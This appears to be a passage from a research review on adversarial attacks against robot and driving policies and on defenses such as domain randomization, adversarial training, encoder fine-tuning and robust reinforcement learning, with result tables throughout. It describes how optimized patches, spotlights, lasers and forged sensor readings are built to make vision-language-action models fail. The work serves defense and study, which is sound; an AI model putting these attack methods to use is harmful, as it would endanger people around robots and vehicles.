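| Optimized patch with its pixels shuffled | 69.6% |
| Optimized patch (UADA) | 0% |

All three patches had the same size and positions, and the shuffled one had exactly the same colors as the optimized one. Covering part of the background did almost no harm, and neither did the colors, so the loss came from the arrangement of the optimized patch's pixels.

The differences of about one point among the first three rows are too small to be meaningful, since the figure without a patch comes from only 80 runs and has a standard error of about five points. The fall to zero is too large to be chance. These controls show that a policy can tolerate gray and scrambled squares and still have no resistance to an optimized one. They don't test domain randomization directly, because the researchers did not train a second policy with more variation.

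Patches that aren't designed to attack do more damage when they lie close to the object the robot has to handle. Liu, Lin and colleagues placed patches 25 centimeters square under the target object in the LIBERO simulator and tested five policies. Three of these (FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy) are world action models, which also predict how the scene will change. They designed all the patches using FastWAM and adapted a rival attack, TAPDreamer, for comparison.

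| Policy | No patch | Random patch | TAPDreamer patch | Their own patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 41.5% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 88.5% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 82% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 84.75% | 50% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 74.5% | 26% |

For FastWAM, a random patch caused more than half as much loss as the strongest patch. Training with random patches placed on the table could plausibly remove that part of the loss. For the other four policies, a random patch caused only 11% to 25% as much loss as the strongest patch, so most of the damage would remain even if random patches no longer affected them.

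### Ordinary robustness and resistance to attack

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of ordinary variation, including changes in camera position, lighting, background and sensor noise. Most policies were fragile. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 1.1% when the camera moved and to 4.4% when the lighting changed. Policies trained on more varied data generally did better.

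Later work has improved these scores considerably. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success across the varied tasks and 98.2% on the original ones. *ReShoot* (2026) used generated changes to recorded demonstrations and raised success from 82.3% to 85.5%. The largest gain, 22.5 points, was for changes of camera position, even though the method doesn't alter camera position in the demonstrations. Random variation can therefore help a policy handle kinds of change that weren't in its training data. Both results are for natural variation, with no attacker.

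A policy's robustness to the variations in LIBERO-Plus is a poor guide to its robustness against adversarial patches. A version of OpenVLA-OFT that uses only an external camera still completed 92.5% of tasks when the textures of the table and background changed, a drop of less than 3 percentage points. With Lu and colleagues' patch, the same kind of model completed only 5.75%. π0-FAST completed 66.4% of tasks under camera changes, the highest rate of any policy in LIBERO-Plus, but failed every time with Han and colleagues' patch.

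A policy may also tolerate natural variation for reasons other than its training. Fei and colleagues found that several policies still worked in poor lighting because they had a second camera on the robot's wrist. When the researchers blacked out the external camera, three of these policies still completed 43% to 67% of tasks.

Research on image classifiers has given mixed results. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) found that a network trained on many common disturbances was no more resistant to adversarial attacks than an ordinary one, and that adversarial training did not help with common disturbances. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) describes other studies that found some connection, and concludes that researchers disagree. The similarity between training and test images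 may explain part of the disagreement. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) found that augmentation helps most when some of the altered training images resemble the disturbed test images, but very few random patches resemble an optimized one.

The evidence on patches is less favorable to augmentation. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) tested 127 publicly available classifiers with ready-made patches and found that augmentation did not generally make them more robust. Augmentation also made little difference to a patch-detecting program that Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested in *The Unseen Adversaries*. The program recognized unfamiliar patches with 85% accuracy without augmentation, 83% with cutout and 86% with RandAugment, a standard mixture of random changes.

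The same limit appears in walking robots. *Keep on Going* (2025) reports that simple domain randomization did not make humanoid motion policies robust enough, and that disturbances designed by an attacking program exposed weaknesses that remained after this training.

### A spotlight with six settings

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, made one of the few direct comparisons. They trained SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, with and without random changes to the hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness of its images. They then attacked both versions with a simulated spotlight, using a 300-trial search to find a hue, saturation, brightness, intensity, height and beam angle that would push the arm off course. Each result in the table comes from 500 runs.

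| Task suite | Training | No spotlight | Random spotlight | Optimized spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Ordinary | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0% |
| Spatial | Augmented | 79.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Object | Ordinary | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Object | Augmented | 89.8% | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| Long | Ordinary | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0% |
| Long | Augmented | 50.2% | 49.2% | 47.2% |

Random variation defeated this attack almost completely, probably because there were only five image settings to vary. Dividing each setting into five ranges gives 3,125 combinations, which 200,000 training steps can cover many times over. The protection also extended somewhat beyond the changes in the training data, which included no added spotlights or shadows.

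This result calls for some caution because the optimized light harmed the augmented model about as little as random lights did. Either no setting is more harmful than a typical random one, the search failed, or the light was optimal only against the ordinary model. An attacker who searched against the augmented model might do better, though with only six settings, a much more harmful light may not exist.

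The augmentation that protected the model also taught it to ignore color. The augmented model did as well on gray images as on color ones, while the ordinary model's success fell to between 0% and 10% on gray images. On a real arm, the researchers asked the robot to pick up either a red or a blue ball, which were otherwise identical. Under normal light, the robot succeeded 78.8% of the time with ordinary training and 48.8% (39 of 80 trials) with augmentation. The augmented robot took the wrong ball in 37 trials, so its choice between the two was close to chance.

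Watanabe and colleagues fixed this by leaving hue unchanged and varying only the other four settings, a method they call ChromaGuard. Success with the colored balls rose to 95% under normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. On a task that didn't depend on color, success under attack was 67.5%, compared with 0% for ordinary training. ChromaGuard helped the larger π0.5 much less on the colored-ball task, where success was 51.3% under normal light, but π0.5 often confused the colors even with ordinary training.

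The researchers describe ChromaGuard as adversarial training and write its objective as a worst case, but they sample the settings at random because finding the worst ones at every step would take too much computation. ChromaGuard therefore minimizes the average loss, as other domain randomization does. That seems adequate for a handful of image settings. No published study appears to have made the equivalent comparison for robot policies and patches, which would mean training one policy with random textures and another without, then optimizing a separate patch against each.

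### Where random training does help

Many attackers can't optimize a patch against the exact model they face. In the comparison by Liu, Lin and colleagues, the TAPDreamer patch lowered π0's success by 18.5 points, while a random patch lowered it by 16.75. A policy that had learned to tolerate random patches might lose very little to such an attack. Placement also matters. When the researchers moved their own patch from under the object to the lower right of the table, π0's success rose from 26% to 82.5%. A badly printed patch probably also behaves more like a random one, because it loses some of its harmful pattern. *IPG* (2025) suggests that a detector that tolerates ordinary occlusion may be harder to attack with a patch.

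But the ImageNet-Patch result limits how much to expect, since those patches were also ready-made and augmentation still didn't generally help.

Training on noisy images might help when noise makes a patch more effective. Kumar and Agarwal found that ResNet-50 classified 60.9% of images correctly with a patch in view and 12.5% when they also added random bright and dark pixels. They don't report accuracy with noise alone, so the noise may have caused part of this drop without affecting how well the patch worked. Their attack success rate, which rose from 7% to 30%, is more informative. It must exclude some errors, because the classifier was wrong on 39.1% of images with the patch alone and 87.5% with both. If it counts only images given the label the attacker wanted, noise alone would rarely produce that label, so the noise must have strengthened the patch.

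Random variation during training also helps when combined with masking. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, blending gray over suspicious regions raised OpenVLA's success under attack from 0% to 37.5%. This can work only because OpenVLA tolerates gray squares. It succeeds 67.9% of the time with a gray patch in view, which is roughly the most that perfect gray masking could restore. The gap between 37.5% and 67.9% comes largely from covering the wrong places. A policy that fails when part of its view is gray would gain little from this defense. Training on masked images can fix that, as it did for the traffic-sign classifier with double masking.

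### What random variation costs

Augmentation adds little to training time because changing the colors of an image takes far less computation than running the network. SmolVLA took about 114 hours to train on one graphics card with or without augmentation.

The effect of training variation on clean performance depends on what varies and by how much. In the spotlight study, augmentation changed clean success by less than 2 points on two task suites but lowered it by 8 points on the long tasks. *ReShoot* also rewrote the robot's instructions during training, and its policy did worse on LIBERO-Plus's language tests because the new wording differed from that in the tests.

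Training with a very wide range of random variation can make a policy too cautious. *PIN-WM* (2025) explains that uniform sampling often covers far more conditions than the real world contains, which makes learning harder and can lower performance. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) describes the same problem for tasks whose physics or rewards vary widely. For example, a robot trained for both very slippery and very rough floors may walk slowly on all of them. Adding more variation to guard against unknown attacks can make the robot worse at its job and still miss the patterns an attacker would choose.

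## Does training on simulated attacks protect against new ones?

Training on simulated attacks gives partial protection against new ones. One robot model failed every task with an optimized patch in view, but completed about a third of them after such training. It also became more resistant to two attacks that the training hadn't included. But an attacker can design a new patch against the retrained model. In tests on a person detector, such patches still worked after repeated rounds of training.

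### One training step

In adversarial training, a program recomputes the attack against the model as the model learns. For patches, the objective is

min over θ of max over p of E[L(f(x ⊕ t(p)), y)]

where θ stands for the parameters of the model f, x for an image, y for the correct output, p for the patch, t for a random viewing condition and L for the loss. The attacker chooses the patch but not the viewing condition, so the formula takes the worst patch and averages over images and conditions.

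A typical training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of images and the current patch, which starts as random pixels.
2. For each image, draw a random position, size, angle and lighting, and insert the patch accordingly.
3. Calculate how each pixel of the patch affects the average loss, and change the patch slightly to raise the loss. Some methods repeat this several times.
4. Keep the patch fixed and adjust the model to lower its loss on the patched images, and usually on clean ones too.

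The next step searches for a patch that fools the slightly changed model. The search finds a harmful patch but not necessarily the worst one, so the training doesn't guarantee that the model will resist patches the search didn't find.

Simulated conditions have to resemble those in which a printed patch will appear. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) varied each patch's colors, rotated it by up to 30 degrees, changed its perspective and resized it. Color changes can simulate different lighting and errors in printing. The researchers also penalized invalid colors and abrupt differences between neighboring pixels. *VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) lists conditions including shifts in position and mild sensor noise. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) adds occlusion, the robot's own motion and automatic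 camera exposure. If training leaves out these effects, real patches may look different from the ones the model was trained on.

Simulating too many conditions can also make the training attacks weaker. A patch that has to work from every angle is usually less effective from any one angle than a patch made for that angle. If a robot's camera never moves, an attacker can design a patch for its exact view, so the training should also include patches made for that view.

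### Repeated rounds against a detector of people

Bayer and colleagues tested alternating rounds of attack and defense. They optimized a patch to hide people from YOLOv10, a fast object detector, and then trained the detector on images with that patch. They optimized another patch against the hardened detector and repeated the cycle, producing five hardened versions. During training, each person had a 25% chance of carrying a patch. A much higher share could teach the detector that the patch is part of a person.

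In the simplest setup, which used one new patch per round, average precision on clean images hardly changed. It was 0.59 at the start, 0.58 in rounds one to four and 0.59 in round five. Plain gray squares lowered average precision to 0.52 in every round because they hid part of the person.

Adversarial patches lowered precision by a further 0.10 on average across all detector-patch combinations. The largest drop was 0.16, to about 0.36. Only about half of the people in the test had patches, so precision probably fell more for them. Every hardened detector resisted first-round patches better than the original did, but patches from later rounds lowered precision more on average.

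The researchers then tried three new patches per round. Each round of training made the detector more resistant to that round's patches but less resistant to the previous round's. Keeping all the old patches in the training set solved this. Newer patches still worked, however, and Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone isn't enough.

Hardening one detector can also help an attacker against others. When training used only the latest patches, second-round patches did clearly more damage than first-round patches to 21 other, unhardened detectors.

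Five rounds are too few to show whether the attacker or the defender eventually wins. Each patch took about 3.5 hours to optimize on one graphics card, which limited the number of rounds. Training patches were also wider than test patches, at 75% to 90% of the shorter side of the box around a person, compared with 50%. Training on the tested size might have given better protection.

All of these patches were digital, but the adversarial clothes described earlier gave a similar result in front of a real camera. The adversarially trained detector resisted clothes designed to fool an undefended detector, but it usually missed people wearing clothes designed to fool it.

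### Fine-tuning a robot's vision encoder

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents a patch attack called EDPA and a defense against it. The attack searches for a patch that changes the vision encoder's features as much as possible and disrupts their match with the words of the instruction.

The defense retrains only the encoder, to minimize

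½ ‖E(x) − E₀(x)‖² + ½ ‖E(x ⊕ p) − E₀(x)‖²

where E₀ is the original encoder and E is the new one. The left half keeps the features of clean images the same. The right half makes the features of a patched image match those that the original encoder gives for the same image without the patch. The rest of the robot model stays unchanged.

The program updates the patch throughout training and restarts it from random pixels every 1,000 steps, so that the encoder doesn't learn to resist just one pattern. Sometimes the patch covers an object the robot needs, such as a bottle. The encoder then has to produce features for an object that isn't visible, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this could harm the encoder.

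The tests used OpenVLA with patches of 50 by 50 pixels. The table shows success rates, converted from the reported failure rates. The training did not include the UPA and UADA attacks, which directly target the robot's movements.

| In the camera's view | Before, all suites | After, Spatial | After, Object | After, Goal | After, Long | After, all suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 74.7% | 82.1% | 82.7% | 77.2% | 51.0% | 73.3% |
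| Random noise patch | 53.3% | 80.6% | 84.0% | 77.0% | 49.8% | 72.9% |
| EDPA patch | 0% | 60.6% | 41.4% | 26.1% | 8.8% | 34.2% |
| UPA patch | 2.6% | 53.4% | 56.1% | 31.7% | 13.3% | 38.6% |
| UADA patch | 2.6% | 34.6% | 41.2% | 8.4% | 2.6% | 21.7% |

Random noise patches became almost harmless, but the robot still failed about two thirds of its tasks under EDPA. On long tasks it failed more than 90% of the time, probably because it had more chances to make an error it couldn't correct.

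The protection transferred to UPA and UADA. But Xu and colleagues noticed that patches from all three attacks resemble a robot arm, so these two may not have differed much from the attack used to train the encoder. A patch that makes a bottle seem to be somewhere else would be a harder test. Xu and colleagues also used the same patch size in every test of the defense, so the results don't show whether it would withstand a larger patch.

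Xu and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed the test patches against the hardened encoder. If they didn't recompute them, an adaptive attacker could probably reduce the success rate under EDPA to less than 34.2%.

The check that compares the image with the arm's joint angles restored more performance, raising OpenVLA's success rate under UADA to 64% in its own test. But fine-tuning adds no delay while the robot operates. The choice of model also matters. Without any defense, π0 completed 53.9% of tasks under EDPA, more than the hardened OpenVLA. However, π0 had a second camera on the wrist, and other attacks may work better against it.

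VLAGuard also retrains only the vision encoder. Its attack draws the model's attention to the patch, and its defense trains the encoder to keep attention on the gripper and the target object, and steady from frame to frame. Yin and Zhang report that in simulation, OpenVLA's failure rate under attack fell from 100% to 25.9%. In 2,000 trials with real robots, average success under severe patch attacks rose from 23.0% to 67.4%.

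Their threat model gives the attacker access to the defense's gradients, so the attacker could recompute the patch against the hardened model. If the tests used such patches, the simulated result is extraordinary, because OpenVLA failed 25.3% of tasks in Xu and colleagues' tests even without a patch. The result needs an independent test with a different attack, since a defense built around attention might miss a patch that misleads the robot without drawing much of the model's attention.

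### Training on the most harmful disturbance

*RobustVLA*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), compares random and worst-case training on the same robot model, π0. The method chooses among several kinds of disturbance, such as blur, rotated images and reworded instructions. At training step n, it picks the disturbance i with the highest value of

rᵢ + α√(log n / nᵢ)

where rᵢ is how much the disturbance raises the model's loss, nᵢ is how often the method has already chosen it, and α sets how much to favor rarely chosen ones. It also searches for the most harmful faint noise, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 levels. The full method adds worst-case errors to the robot's actions during training.

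| Training | No disturbance | Average over six camera disturbances | External force, absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 62.6% | 37.1% |
| Randomly chosen input disturbances | 94.8% | 69.9% | 31.9% |
| Most harmful input disturbances | 94.9% | 87.0% | 37.9% |
| Full method | 95.5% | 90.0% | 40.8% |

Training on disturbances chosen to be harmful clearly worked better than training on random ones. The benefit barely extended to external forces on the arm, which weren't in the training. On a real arm, with only 25 training demonstrations, success on one task under disturbance rose from 37.5% to 92.5%. But Guo and colleagues tested fixed kinds of disturbance and didn't recompute an attack against the hardened model. They also didn't test patches, which can change pixels by far more than 8 levels.

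Training on mild disturbances may not protect against strong ones, even of the same kind. *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on gradually stronger random disturbances and then on clean data. OpenVLA trained this way completed 65% of tasks under mild random noise. Under the stronger noise used in the comparison with RobustVLA, it completed only 1%, while RobustVLA's version of OpenVLA completed 60.9%. The STRONG-VLA version of π0 completed 81.3% under the stronger noise, so the base model also matters.

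Xie and colleagues report that protection transferred poorly to unfamiliar visual disturbances. OpenVLA's average success under four kinds of changing noise was 68.6% both before and after training. But training had little room to help, because the noise had lowered the original model's success by less than two percentage points. The test closest to a patch attack used small squares of random noise, which were also used in training. Success on that test rose from 50.3% to 57.8%.

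They also tested two tasks on a real arm. Across color changes, rotated images and changing noise, successes rose from 29 to 42 out of 60. Without disturbances, successes fell from 18 to 16 out of 20, which could easily be chance. None of these disturbances was an optimized attack.

### Lasers, projected light and sound

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply adversarial training to interference with a robot's cameras and microphone. Their six camera attacks use lasers, projected images, electromagnetic signals and ultrasound. To simulate a laser, they record the pattern it leaves in a real camera and add it to the simulator's images at one of three strengths. They simulate ultrasound, which can mislead a camera's image stabilizer, by blurring the image. They then check the simulated results with physical attacks on a Franka arm.

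The defense trains the model first on clean data and then on a mix of clean and attacked data. The paper reports that this makes the model more robust to the attacks and preserves its performance on clean data. It describes the attacks as out-of-distribution, apparently because ordinary training data doesn't include them. Resisting these attacks is different from resisting a kind of interference that was also absent from the defensive training.

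Simulation should work better for these attacks than for patches because they have far fewer settings. The spotlight that Watanabe and colleagues tested had only six, and random training covered them well. But if a laser saturates the whole image, training can't recover the missing information, and the robot needs another camera or has to stop. Separate lidar and radar networks also need their own simulated attacks, because training on disturbed camera images doesn't prepare them for forged echoes.

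### Predicting the paths of other vehicles

Adversarial training helped little against the cardboard objects that make a parked car seem about to pull out. When Lou and colleagues fine-tuned the model that predicts the car's path, the share of predicted collisions under attack fell only from 40% to 35%. Average error in ordinary scenes rose slightly, from 2.18 to 2.22 meters. Their separate check for physically impossible turns helped more.

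Earlier results were much better for attacks that directly alter a nearby vehicle's recorded path. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), adversarial training reduced prediction error under attack by 46% and raised error without an attack by 2.6%. When the researchers connected the predictor to a planner, attacks led to 10 collisions with the ordinary version and none with the adversarially trained one.

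The realism of the simulated attacks may explain part of the difference. *AdvDO* (2022) compared training against two attacks and found that one produced a much less robust predictor, possibly because that attack generated paths no real car would follow. But a lidar error can make a parked car appear to move in ways no driver would choose, and a predictor trained only on plausible driving may be unprepared for that.

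Some driving systems now train in a closed loop. *LLM-attacker* (2025) calculates the paths on which several hostile vehicles are most likely to cause a collision, trains the driving system on them, and recalculates them as the system changes. This prepares a car for dangerous drivers but not for false sensor readings. No driving study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a car this way against printed patches or forged lidar signals.

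## How much ordinary performance does a robustly trained policy give up?

On standard simulated tasks, robust training has reduced a policy's ordinary performance by anywhere from nothing to about half. Policies trained with WocaR, one of the better methods, lose at most about 15% on four of these tasks. When the policy must also stay within safety limits under attack, the loss is 10% to 56%. Some of the loss comes from the policy being more cautious, but much of it occurs because the training methods fail to find better policies.

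### A real world and a falsified view

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this kind of attack as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in a true state s, but the attacker shows the policy a false state ŝ from a permitted set B(s). The policy chooses its action from the false state, while the reward and the next state depend on the true one. For example, a car with a forged satellite position plans its turn from the wrong place and can hit a wall.

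The return is the total reward in an episode. For a fixed policy, the lowest average return an attacker can cause from state s is

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[r + γV(s′)]

where the policy acts on ŝ, r is the reward, s′ is the next true state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less.

Without an attacker, at least one deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, performs as well as any other policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that this does not always hold under attack. If an attacker can make two states look like each other, a deterministic policy may be wrong every time, while one that chooses randomly is sometimes right. They also show that there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state, so a designer may have to accept worse results in some states to get better ones in others.

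### Why the worst case favors caution

Suppose an obstacle blocks a car's path 10% of the time. Driving on earns 10 points if the road is clear and loses 100 if it is blocked, while stopping earns 0. A car that drives on whenever the road looks clear earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 points on average.

If an attacker always hides the obstacles, the same car earns 9 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. A car that always stops earns 0 with or without the attacker. Training for the worst case therefore produces a car that never moves, which gives up all 9 points when nobody attacks.

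If the attacker hides each obstacle with probability q, going earns 9 − 10q on average. Always stopping is better only when q is above 0.9, so the worst-case policy makes sense only if the attacker hides almost every obstacle. But this threshold depends heavily on the crash penalty. With a penalty of −1,000, going earns 9 − 100q on average, and stopping is better once q exceeds 0.09.

The threshold also depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker can't hide an obstacle, going when the road looks clear is also the best worst-case policy, so the robust policy gives up no ordinary performance. If the attacker can also show false obstacles on clear roads, again with probability q, going earns 9 − 19q and the threshold falls to 0.47.

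A cautious policy can sometimes take a safer route instead of stopping. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a valley with two bridges, a short, narrow one and a wide one that takes longer to reach. In fog, the wide bridge is the better choice, and its only drawback is a longer walk.

### How the training methods work

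SA-PPO, the method in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 study, adds a smoothness penalty to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For an action that consists of one number, the penalty in each state is

½ · max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / σ²

where μ is the policy's average action and σ is the random spread it uses during training. If a false reading can change a steering command from 0.1 to 0.5 and σ is 0.2, the penalty is ½ × (0.4 / 0.2)² = 2.

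The study proves that the loss under attack is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that constant is about 19,800 times the largest single reward. The bound is a good reason to make the policy smoother, but it is far too loose to predict actual losses.

A smooth policy can still be dangerous. If a robot's route runs along the edge of a drop, even a slight change in its action may send it over, so the route itself has to change.

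*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents ATLA, which trains the policy against a learned attacker. Finding the best attack on a fixed policy is a reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker chooses false readings and earns the negative of the robot's reward. ATLA trains the attacker, then the policy, and repeats. Training the attacker requires running the policy many times, but doesn't require access to its gradients.

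Learned attacks are also much stronger than earlier ones. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the strongest earlier attack lowered an ordinary policy's return from 5,687 to 268. The learned attack lowered it to −872 by making the robot walk backward.

Training an attacker requires a lot of extra simulation. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoid this with WocaR, which estimates the worst-case value of each action directly:

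Q(s, a) = r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′)

A(s′) contains every action that a permitted false reading could make the policy take next. If a false reading could make a car drive into an obstacle, A(s′) contains both "go" and "stop", and the formula uses the value of the crash. Training then balances this worst-case value against the ordinary one, with a weight the designer chooses. WocaR also applies a stronger smoothness penalty in states where a wrong action would be costly. It needed half as many training steps as ATLA on three of four tasks.

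### Clean and attacked return

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, retested ATLA and WocaR against PA-AD, a newer attack that first identifies the most harmful action and then finds a false reading that makes the policy take it. They also tested their own method, which chooses among five policies.

The table combines their results with those of the 2021 ATLA study. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the return under the most harmful attack in that study. The attacker could change each normalized sensor reading by at most 0.05 to 0.15, depending on the task.

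| Method | Year of test | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ordinary training) | 2021 | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| SA-PPO | 2021 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty | 2021 | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| The same ATLA method | 2024 | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 5,359 / 220 |
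| WocaR | 2024 | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,032 / 4,269 | 5,596 / 3,164 |
| Choice among five policies | 2024 | 3,652 / 2,526 | 6,319 / 5,803 | 7,095 / 4,411 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

Without an attack, SA-PPO's return was 49% lower than PPO's on HalfCheetah and 25% lower on Ant, but 17% higher on Hopper. WocaR gave up less, with returns 15% lower than PPO's on HalfCheetah, 7% lower on Walker2d and 2% lower on Ant.

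Returns measured under attack are less reliable than clean returns, because a stronger attack can lower them. On Ant, ATLA's return was 3,765 under the 2021 attacks but only 220 under PA-AD. SA-PPO's return would probably also fall under a stronger attack. None of these figures is a guaranteed minimum, unlike the certified reward bounds described earlier.

Robust training sometimes barely lowers ordinary performance. In the video game Pong, Liang and colleagues' policy kept the maximum score of 21 without an attack and scored 19.7 under the PA-AD attack, compared with −19 for an ordinarily trained policy. In another game, BankHeist, robust training lowered the score without an attack by 7% and raised the score under PA-AD from 102 to 754.

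These results, like the reward certificates, apply better to forged speeds or positions than to printed patches, which Liang and colleagues leave to future work. Retraining OpenVLA's vision encoder against patches, described earlier, only slightly reduced the model's success rate when no patch was present.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) extends learned attackers to algorithms that reuse stored experience and so need less new simulation. For driving, the closest comparisons in the studies discussed earlier are for models that predict other vehicles' paths. Adversarial training raised their error on ordinary inputs by about 2% to 3%, but lost performance is harder to distinguish from added caution when a policy must choose when to brake.

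### Attacks that cause safety violations

A robot can earn a high reward while breaking safety rules. Safe reinforcement learning therefore measures task reward and safety violations separately, and looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping violations below a limit. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) shows that this policy usually operates right at the limit, so a slightly false sensor reading can push it over.

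One attack maximizes the violation cost, and another maximizes the reward. Maximizing the reward can also cause violations, because robots can often earn more by breaking the rules. In one task, a simulated wheeled robot earned points for speed but had to obey a speed limit. Both attacks raised its reward from 561 to 625 and its violation cost from 0.16 to 184. An operator who watched only the reward would think the robot was doing better than usual.

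The researchers then trained policies against the cost-maximizing attack. The table shows the average violation cost under whichever of the two attacks caused more violations.

| Task | Clean reward, ordinary training | Clean reward, adversarial training | Violation cost under attack, ordinary | Violation cost under attack, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 561 | 506 | 184 | 0.02 |
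| Drone, running | 346 | 263 | 79 | 13 |
| Ant, running | 703 | 615 | 121 | 5 |
| Car, circling | 447 | 270 | 89 | 9 |
| Drone, circling | 707 | 310 | 24 | 11 |
| Ant, circling | 187 | 122 | 81 | 9 |

Adversarial training greatly reduced violations in most tasks but lowered the clean reward by 10% to 24% for running and 35% to 56% for circling. The circling robots earn the most reward by following a circle that extends beyond the safe area, so keeping a margin from the boundary reduces their reward.

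The smoothness penalty was a poor substitute. On the car's circling task, the policy trained with it kept almost all the clean reward, but its violation cost under the cost-maximizing attack was 126, compared with 39 for ordinary training. In some other tasks, policies trained with a version of this penalty barely moved. One drone never broke a rule but earned a reward of 0.3 instead of 346.

### Assuming a weaker attacker

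A designer can make a policy less cautious by assuming that the worst attack happens only some of the time. In one method from Nakanishi and colleagues, the policy receives the most harmful false reading with a set probability and a random one otherwise. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an older, similar model in which an attacker corrupts the robot's actions with a fixed probability.

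This works well if the assumption is right. In the braking example, a car trained for q = 0.5 would go when the road looks clear and average 4 points under that attack. But an attacker who knows this can hide every obstacle and reduce the average to −1.

Nakanishi and colleagues' tests show the same weakness. Another of their methods draws 64 noisy readings and favors the more harmful ones without always choosing the worst. On Hopper, policies trained this way did worse than policies trained with a smoothness penalty when the attack was stronger than training had assumed. On HalfCheetah, training with almost purely random noise gave a higher return without an attack but less protection against one.

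### Remembering past observations

A policy with memory can compare a suspicious reading with earlier ones. In the 2021 ATLA study, adding memory to adversarially trained policies raised returns on all four tasks, both with and without an attack. On Walker2d, without the smoothness penalty, the return rose from 3,138 to 3,920 with no attack and from 2,213 to 3,219 under attack. Memory did not reliably help without adversarial training, and an ordinary policy with memory scored −513 on Ant under attack.

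The braking example shows when memory helps. Suppose the car gets two views of the road and stops if either shows an obstacle, while an attacker hides the obstacle in each view independently with probability q. Going then earns an average of 9 − 10q². At q = 0.5, this is 6.5, up from 4 with a single view. At q = 1, it is still −1, because the attacker always hides the obstacle in both views.

A policy with memory can withstand constant attack if the attacker can't erase all the useful information. Zhang and colleagues showed this in a small grid world where the attacker could shift the robot's apparent position by one square. The memoryless policy that was best without an attacker repeatedly led the robot into a trap. A policy that used past observations and actions reached the goal with almost no loss.

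However, that policy was designed for one known attacker. An adaptive attacker could try to make the false readings consistent with the robot's past movements, as the attacks on tracking and positioning systems did. PA-AD's success against ATLA on Ant also shows that memory combined with adversarial training can fail against a new attack.

### Choosing among policies during use

Liu and colleagues' method from *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* keeps several policies, some better without an attack and others better under particular attacks. It picks one at random for each episode and gradually raises the probability of those that earn more. With K policies, T episodes and H steps per episode, each worth up to one point, the average shortfall from the best single policy in the set is at most

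2H · √(K log K / T)

For five policies and 800 episodes, the bound is 20% of the maximum possible return. Guaranteeing 5% would take almost 13,000 episodes. In practice, the method found the best policy within 800 episodes, and its returns were higher than ATLA's on all four tasks, both with and without attacks. Training took about twice as long as for earlier methods.

Eight hundred attacked episodes are acceptable in a simulator but not in a real car. After a long period without attacks, a car using this method would almost always choose the policy that drives ahead when the road looks clear. An attacker could wait until then to hide an obstacle, and the first evidence of the attack might be a crash. In the researchers' tests with attacks that switched on and off, the method's average return stayed above those of its rivals, but a high average does not rule out a single disastrous episode.

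The method also requires the reward earned so far. In a simulator this figure is always correct, but a real robot may have to calculate it from the same sensor readings the attacker is falsifying.

Even an ideal choice among a few policies may not be enough. Liu and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and H steps in which any set of fewer than 2ᴴ policies can fall at least a quarter of a point short of the best response to some attack. For 20 steps, 2ᴴ is over a million. In their experiments, three or fewer policies were enough to beat the earlier methods, so ordinary tasks may be much easier than this artificial one.

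### How much of the loss is avoidable?

In the braking example, the loss of 9 points is unavoidable because, with only one view of the road, no policy can earn 9 points without an attack and also avoid a negative score when the attacker always hides obstacles. For complex tasks, nobody can calculate the best possible trade-off, but if one policy beats another both with and without an attack, some of the second policy's loss was avoidable.

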